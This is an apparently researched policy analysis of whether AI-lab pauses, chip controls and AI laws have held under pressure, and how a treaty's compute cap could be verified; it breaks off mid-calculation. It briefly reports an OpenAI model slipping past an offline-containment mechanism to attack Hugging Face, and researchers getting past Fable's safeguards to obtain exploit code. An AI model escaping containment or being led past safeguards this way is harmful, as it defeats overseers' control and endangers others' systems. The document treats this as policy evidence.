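Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones may matter more than a six-week delay, because it applies again with each new model. Lifland predicts that if the company kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. But Anthropic has called the wait an experiment, so it has promised much less than the estimate assumes.

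Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, since Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors and Lifland is estimating how much extra time the world gets. The comparison is discouraging for voluntary restraint, because a company can give up a large part of its lead and delay dangerous AI by less than a week. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft of the weights, a benefit Lifland's estimate doesn't include.

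Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. But another thought that an insider would expose a fake pause, and a third pointed to other sacrifices, especially moving researchers into safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

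The staff transfers are better evidence than the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to begin the run. The only outsiders who might be able to check such a schedule in future are the evaluators who have started working inside the company.

### Rivals, investors and staff

The table sets out the main cases since 2023.

| What the company promised or did | How long it lasted | Pressure on it | How it ended |
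|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause training if safeguards lag behind | September 2023 to February 2026 | Competitors moving ahead without similar promises | Anthropic made delay depend on its lead and on the level of risk |
| OpenAI: safeguard requirements with no clause on rivals | December 2023 to April 2025 | Fear that rivals would release riskier systems | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust to rivals' conduct |
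| OpenAI: partial pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for the largest run | Research delays, demand for Astra | OpenAI resumed most work under tighter controls |
| Anthropic: partial pause in training | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Risk of losing customers to a better model | Anthropic resumed with new blocking tools |
| OpenAI: halt to training and evaluation of its strongest models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Competitive cost of idle research | OpenAI resumed without live internet access |
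| Anthropic: delay to pretraining | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | Rivals a few months behind or ahead | Still in force in early December |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Announced November 2026 | Slower research than rivals | Still an experiment |

The promises to pause lasted much longer than the pauses themselves, and the two hardly overlapped. Anthropic announced no pause in training during the 29 months when its policy contained a firm promise to pause, then announced two within ten months of withdrawing it. The models of 2023 to 2025 may not have been dangerous enough to trigger the promise, or a company may find it easier to pause when it can choose when and for how long. Either way, Anthropic's weakening of its written promise did not predict what it would do after a frightening incident.

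Amodei says the leading companies are usually a few months apart, and no completed or planned pause is longer than that. We therefore can't tell from these pauses whether a company would keep pausing while a rival overtook it. The critics' premise that a company can't hold back alone would be false if taken strictly, since a company can plainly do so for a few weeks. But it could still be true of a pause of a year or more, which many safety researchers want.

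It is harder to tell whether rivals sped up in response. A company that did so would have little reason to announce it, and Anthropic's latest delay had been public for less than a week by 5 December. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, but each was reacting to its own incidents. At a September staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui noted that the labs might struggle to agree. Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

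Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. This counts against the idea that shareholders will force a company to abandon any pause, but it is only one morning's trading, and the rise has other possible explanations. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have agreed with Lifland that the delay would hardly slow the company down. The rise would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had given up a year's revenue.

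Altman, too, seems to think that investors can wait. Basu reports that Altman would delay OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Companies also faced pressure to hold back, which critics tend to leave out of their argument. By September OpenAI faced employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers. In November more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on AI that improves itself. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Several prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company. An AI company depends on a small number of highly skilled people, many of whom are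 worried about what they are building, and losing them also makes it harder to compete.

Amodei thinks companies can use this pressure deliberately. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible for practices such as outside evaluation, which a rival can copy without falling behind, but it seems weaker for a long halt, because every rival that kept going would gain an advantage.

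Altman has also said that more safety work would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). That confidence helps a company commercially, particularly after its models have broken into other people's systems. A company that restrained itself to maintain confidence would be most willing to do so just after an incident, and less willing once the public had stopped paying attention.

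### The White House accord

On 29 September the Trump administration tried to turn some of these practices into a common promise. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

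1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

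The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, governments might eventually write the measures into law. Amodei signed the accord but called it "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

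The signatories had little to lose, since several of the accord's practices were already in place at their companies, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Those practices had not always worked. An OpenAI model, for example, got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The accord also sets no limit on the speed or scale of training, so a company could comply fully without slowing down.

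A close precedent is the set of voluntary promises seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and protect the weights. Three years later, after a series of escapes, the companies were making similar promises in somewhat more detail. This suggests that voluntary agreements can spread good practice across an industry, but that companies agree much more easily on how to check their work than on how much of it to do. The outside auditors may still matter, because a government that later wanted to limit training would need people who already knew how to inspect a lab.

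### The legal obstacle to stopping together

Companies that would lose by stopping alone could agree to stop together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop better products more slowly could violate it.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled on a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for avoiding competition. AI companies could argue that a pause differs from a ban on competitive bidding because it restricts a dangerous activity and doesn't fix a price, but few of them would want to test that argument in court.

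On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks hard to prove from public statements alone, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without some evidence of an agreement. But the suit gives lawyers at every lab a reason to advise against the detailed conversations a joint pause would require.

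Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In September Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Hanley and Rao regard the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse, and they reasonably worry that a broad exemption would let the largest developers agree on rules that mainly hurt smaller ones. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

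Companies have therefore had to choose between pausing alone, which is legal but exposes them to competitors, and pausing together, which would protect them from one another but might expose them to legal action. All the pauses since 2023 have been by companies acting alone. They are good evidence of what a firm will do when it can't bind its rivals, and they support the case for a treaty almost as well as the case against it. When Anthropic withdrew its promise, it objected to stopping while others continued. OpenAI now makes the same argument for shared rules, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further, because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal does not define the thresholds.

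A law or treaty would remove that objection, at least among the companies it covered, and a company that obeyed a statute would not be making an illegal agreement with its competitors. Companies would still be tempted to seek exceptions, and their willingness to sign a general statement is weak evidence of how hard they would lobby against a binding numerical limit. The cases also do not show how governments would behave. OpenAI could end its September halt as soon as its own executives were satisfied, but under a treaty that decision would belong to officials with military rivals and elections to think about.

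## Whether government limits on AI have survived pressure

No government has yet capped frontier training, so the evidence on how long a cap would last is indirect. Since 2023 governments have required developers to report large training runs, restricted the sale of chips, written safety duties for AI products and twice made a company take a chatbot offline. Companies could not waive these limits, so they are a better test of the advocates' claim than anything OpenAI or Anthropic promised. But a pause would cost the industry far more than any of them did. A limit that gave way under light pressure is therefore strong evidence that a pause would erode, while one that held is only weak evidence that a pause would last.

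### The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times what GPT-4 probably used. They had to report their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. A developer could still train a model of any size, as long as it filed the reports.

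The order's main opponents were Republicans, who promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it because they thought it held back innovation. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The requirement had lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order because he disliked it and could cancel it alone. The cost to industry can't explain the revocation. CGTN (2026) describes the order as a light-touch approach that fell short of what many experts wanted, and no publicly released model was known to have crossed its threshold at the time. The order closely resembles the pause by executive order that Karnofsky expected the next president to cancel.

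Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety measures, but by May 2026 was negotiating with the leading labs over a system of its own. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Developers can decline, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that the order rules out mandatory approval.

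### Chip export controls since 2022

American limits on chips have lasted much longer. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China, and until January 2026 the Commerce Department's default was to refuse one, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

In this case it is possible to measure roughly how far a binding limit has moved. From October 2023 the main threshold was a score of 4,800. Regulators calculate the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, manages about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the much stronger H200 manages about 989 trillion:

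H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H20 was at half the limit and the H200 at more than three times the limit.

Until early 2025 the rules mostly got stricter, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits. The Biden administration's last addition, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world and to the weights of the most capable models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it. According to Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026), the administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that even the H20 needed a special licence, which effectively stopped sales. Becher writes in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* that the administration reversed that decision three months later. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could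 sell China the H200 as well.

The Commerce Department turned that announcement into a rule in January 2026. It now considers applications for chips like the H200 case by case. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that, because of the testing, chips made abroad have to enter the United States on their way to China and would presumably incur a new 25% tariff when they do. The government therefore stands to earn money from sales it used to forbid, which gives it a reason to keep allowing them.

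Nvidia had argued for years that the controls were giving its Chinese market to competitors, and some evidence supports this. Caixin Global notes that several Chinese chipmakers gained market share, and that the stock price of one of them, Cambricon, rose more than 500% between September 2024 and January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said in a bureau release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

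Many members of Congress want to tighten the rules again. Senators from both parties have sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act (*Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*), which would require licences for certain chip exports. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports it and two other chip bills. In the first week of December 2026, both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and probably subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

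The chip controls survived a change of president, but with a looser threshold. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way, with the law still in force but the limit several times higher. A pause may be even harder to maintain than the chip controls, which restrict a rival but not American labs. If the US government relaxed a limit on China partly because an American company was losing sales, it would face much more pressure to relax a limit on American labs. Pause advocates could answer that some officials eased the controls because they doubted the controls worked and wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips. Those reasons for easing a limit would carry less weight under a treaty that China was also obeying.

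### Europe postpones some duties and adds a ban

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets rules for AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Companies must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

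In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year delay. A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, ruled out any delay, but in November the Commission proposed one, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the resulting amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Because it took effect six days before the first original deadline, the main high-risk duties have never applied to anyone.

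The same amendment added a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. European politicians had been under pressure to act since January, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of women and children. Few companies wanted to defend such products, and almost none depended on them.

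The part of the Act that most resembles a compute limit has held so far. Since August 2025, anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations has had to notify the Commission, assess the model's most serious risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until August 2026, so the rules have only begun to be tested. Like Biden's order, they let a developer train as large a model as it wants.

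### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

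Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The law creates no power to stop a training run or a release.

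The main threat to SB 53 has come from the federal government, which has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers.

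Legislators have found it harder to go further. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House had passed its own version of the bill, an economic development package, by 148 votes to 2 without this requirement. Negotiators for the two chambers have been discussing the package since 30 July, and Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, warns that the whole package will lapse if they don't finish by 5 January.

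California's experience suggests that a weak law can last and spread where a stronger one can't pass. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and hope the evidence it produces will help governments write better rules later. That is reasonable, but nothing in the first year shows that companies would tolerate a law that stopped them from training models.

### Two orders that took chatbots offline

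On 31 March 2023, nine days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected to a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's use of personal information in training. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate.

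The regulator published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for people who didn't want it to train on their data. The regulator kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a decision OpenAI appealed. The block lasted only four weeks, but it ended as a conditional restriction is supposed to, because OpenAI had done most of what the regulator asked. It affected only one national market, and OpenAI's training continued throughout.

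The US government took a more drastic step in June 2026, when, according to Muhammad Amir's essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Amir cites this as evidence that a pause would fail. Company and official accounts mostly support his description of the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the letter, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

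Anthropic shut both models down for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

Fable and Mythos used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards and was for general use, while a small group of trusted organisations used Mythos for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the exploit test on its own weaker models and on some of its rivals' models, and all of them could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

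On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

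The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied, which is good evidence that the US government can stop a leading company from serving its best model almost immediately. The episode also fits poorly with the critics' account of erosion. The department obtained several concessions before it relented. Amir's point that rival models could find the same flaws is an argument against restricting one company at a time, and treaty advocates would agree with it.

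The order's legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department treated giving a foreigner access to a model over the internet as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this interpretation novel and cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support the opposite one. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

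Members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what authority and criteria the department had used, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, senators also asked, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), what public process the administration used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law with a transparent process and technical standards.

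OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners in late June, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this made government approval an established practice. Five weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory approval. Political pressure can therefore tighten limits as well as loosen them, even under a president who took office promising to deregulate AI.

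### What the lasting limits had in common

| Limit | Who bore the cost | Who could undo it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting threshold | Large developers, very slightly | The president alone | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US chip export controls | Nvidia, other chip companies and Chinese buyers | The administration, by changing its rules | In force, but much looser than in 2023 |
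| EU high-risk duties | Companies in many industries | EU legislators | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU ban on nudification apps | A few disreputable developers | EU legislators | In force since 2 December |
| EU duties for models above 10²⁵ operations | Large developers | EU legislators | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 1047 | Large developers | The governor, by veto | Never became law |
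| California's SB 53 | Large developers, moderately | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | In force and copied by other states |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | OpenAI, in one country | The regulator | Lifted after four weeks, mostly on the regulator's terms |
| US order on Fable and Mythos | Anthropic and its customers | The Commerce Department | Lifted after 18 days, with conditions |

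Nine cases can't settle much, particularly since none of them limited training. Still, the limits that changed fastest were those that a president or a single department could change alone. Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature, and his administration reversed its position on the H20 within three months. Delaying the EU's high-risk duties required a vote by legislators and took about eight months from proposal to law. A legal obligation can disappear faster than a company's promise, so the advocates' distinction between voluntary and binding limits is incomplete without considering how many people have to agree before a binding limit can change.

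One advantage of MIRI's draft treaty is that neither an American president nor a Chinese leader could raise its cap alone. But an American president might be able to withdraw from the treaty without asking Congress. Presidents have done this with several arms control agreements, including the treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002.

The cost of a limit also affects whether it survives, though less consistently than critics suggest. SB 1047, which could have kept valuable products off the market, failed, while SB 53 mostly requires documents and survived. The EU delayed duties that would have burdened companies across the economy, but quickly banned a product that hardly any respectable company sold. Yet Biden's reporting rule was among the cheapest limits and lasted barely a year, while the chip controls have cost Nvidia a great deal and are now in their fifth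 year. Rivalry with China has helped keep the chip controls in place, though critics expect it to erode a pause.

Public support seems to help limits on AI survive when people are angry about something specific, as with nudification. General unease has had less effect. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. Yet none of the eleven AI bills that cleared congressional committees that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

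Polling that finds people think AI is moving too fast doesn't show what they would give up to slow it down, or whether the issue would change their vote. It is better evidence that politicians could defend a limit than that voters would punish them for dropping one. This could change before the 2028 presidential election. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, and both parties are discussing how to campaign on AI.

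### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues write in the newsletter Transformer that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which they consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

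Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July version would have required developers to publish reports on their models and disclose serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's training in an emergency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Trahan's revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the first version, has not formally joined the new one.

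Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would put the administration's current practice into law. Both bills would leave most of the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would directly let the government limit the pace of AI. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026),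 an announcement from her office, Jacobs says Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs" to developing them. Compute is the most obvious input, so this wording could probably support something close to a compute cap. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

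Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. For example, it could order them to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, or at least 70% of it, with another 25% for safety research that they would have to publish. The Fable order is evidence that the government can act quickly, but not that it has the legal authority to impose such a slowdown. Export law covers what foreigners can obtain, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas, although a ban on access by foreign employees would certainly hinder the training. The SAFE AI Act would provide a much firmer legal basis.

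Companies have started trying to shape the legislation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's proposals the following month included a government power to block models. Public criticism may have changed the company's position, or the first draft may have been a negotiating tactic. Either way, Anthropic's first proposal to Congress was weaker than a bill already under discussion, even though its chief executive wants to pace frontier development.

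As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would let a regulator require bounds on AI progress but wouldn't set any. A later administration that disliked the regulator's bounds could loosen them without asking Congress to repeal anything, much as the Commerce Department did with chips.

The timetable makes this more likely. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. If Trump signed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. A new president would take office six months later and could appoint a different commerce secretary.

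## Whether compute limits can be checked, and how long they bind

The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator limit compute, but the regulator would still have to find out how much each developer was using. Compute should be easier to check than most other parts of an AI project. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy or hide.

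How long a limit would keep its force depends on how quickly training methods improve.

### From counting chips to responding

MIRI's draft treaty describes a procedure that starts with finding the chips. Governments could search sales records, look for high power consumption, interview technicians who have built data centres, and require owners to report their chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 is therefore far below what a foreign government could reliably detect. Each country would have to search its own territory for small clusters, with inspectors watching.

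Each government would then give the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped.

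A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would declare it in advance and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors would check that the code used only permitted methods. During the run, the technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a halt if the model showed worrying capabilities.

Inspectors would monitor the registered chips for as long as they were in use. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check the declared results. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so linking them with slow cables would let an owner run existing models but not train new ones.

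Some of this monitoring is routine in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in facilities around the world, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But a data centre is harder to monitor from the outside than a store of uranium, because the same chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work within hours.

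If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. If someone reported a secret site and the treaty's council agreed to a surprise inspection, the host country would have to let a team in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If the team found a violation, the council could take away chips or call for sanctions.

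### What each limit would catch

The size of an unregistered cluster determines how much training its owner could do unseen. In a low-precision format and at half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach the level at which a run needs approval in:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

The same calculation gives the other times in the table.

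| Limit in MIRI's draft | What it would catch | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where approval begins | Medium-sized runs, including any that use unapproved methods | About a week |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training for older models | Large modifications to models that are already available | About ten weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the outright ban | New models near the frontier of mid-2025 | About two years |
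| More than 16 H100s in a cluster | Every supercomputer, and even three standard eight-chip servers in one building | Does not apply |

The cluster limit supports the outright ban well, since two years is a long time to spend on one run. It supports the two lower limits much less, because an unregistered cluster could exceed both within a few months. To enforce the lower limits, governments would have to rely mostly on fear of punishment and on people reporting violations.

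Scher and colleagues accept this partly because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. They also want the approval tier to provide information. If models in that range started to improve quickly, the technical body would learn that somebody had found better methods, and could lower the thresholds.

A developer could also try to spread a large run over many small sites. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a fast network or work together on a task, even in different buildings. It also limits the total memory of an unregistered cluster. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft (not the Matthew Barnett who fears an endless pause), writes that if methods for this kind of training improved, governments could lower the limit on cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a lower limit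 would bring many more owners under inspection, and he thinks a competent adversary might be able to disguise the traffic.

Chips could enforce some limits themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building in a ceiling on operations, a licence that the chip needs to keep working, or a fixed set of other chips it can connect to. They concede that not all of these are ready to use. Chips already sold would also need modification or replacement, so somebody would still have to find them.

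### Chip factories as a point of control

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a market that two or three companies dominate. Inspectors could follow the processors and memory through packaging, testing and assembly to a registered data centre. Today's AI chips are also easy to tell apart from phone chips made in the same factories, because they have large memory and specialised circuits. Under MIRI's draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

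Counting new chips would not be enough, because a hidden stock could be a tiny share of the world's supply and still be large enough for a dangerous training run. Peter Barnett worries about smuggled chips, which may have no reliable paperwork, and about governments that stockpile chips because they expect a ban. The congressional hearings on diverted Nvidia chips suggest that American records already have gaps. Time would help a little, since AI chips typically last only a few years, but better methods would let a hidden stock do more each year even as some of its chips failed.

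Chip production could also become less concentrated. China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, and more independent producers would mean more factories to inspect. Somebody might eventually find a way to make AI chips without today's enormous plants. Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Monitoring chip production is therefore probably the strongest part of the scheme, but its value depends on how soon governments begin, because every year of untracked sales adds to the stock they would later have to find.

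### How a fixed cap loses force

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at C operations, and better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by r each year. After n years, a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that would once have taken:

C × rⁿ

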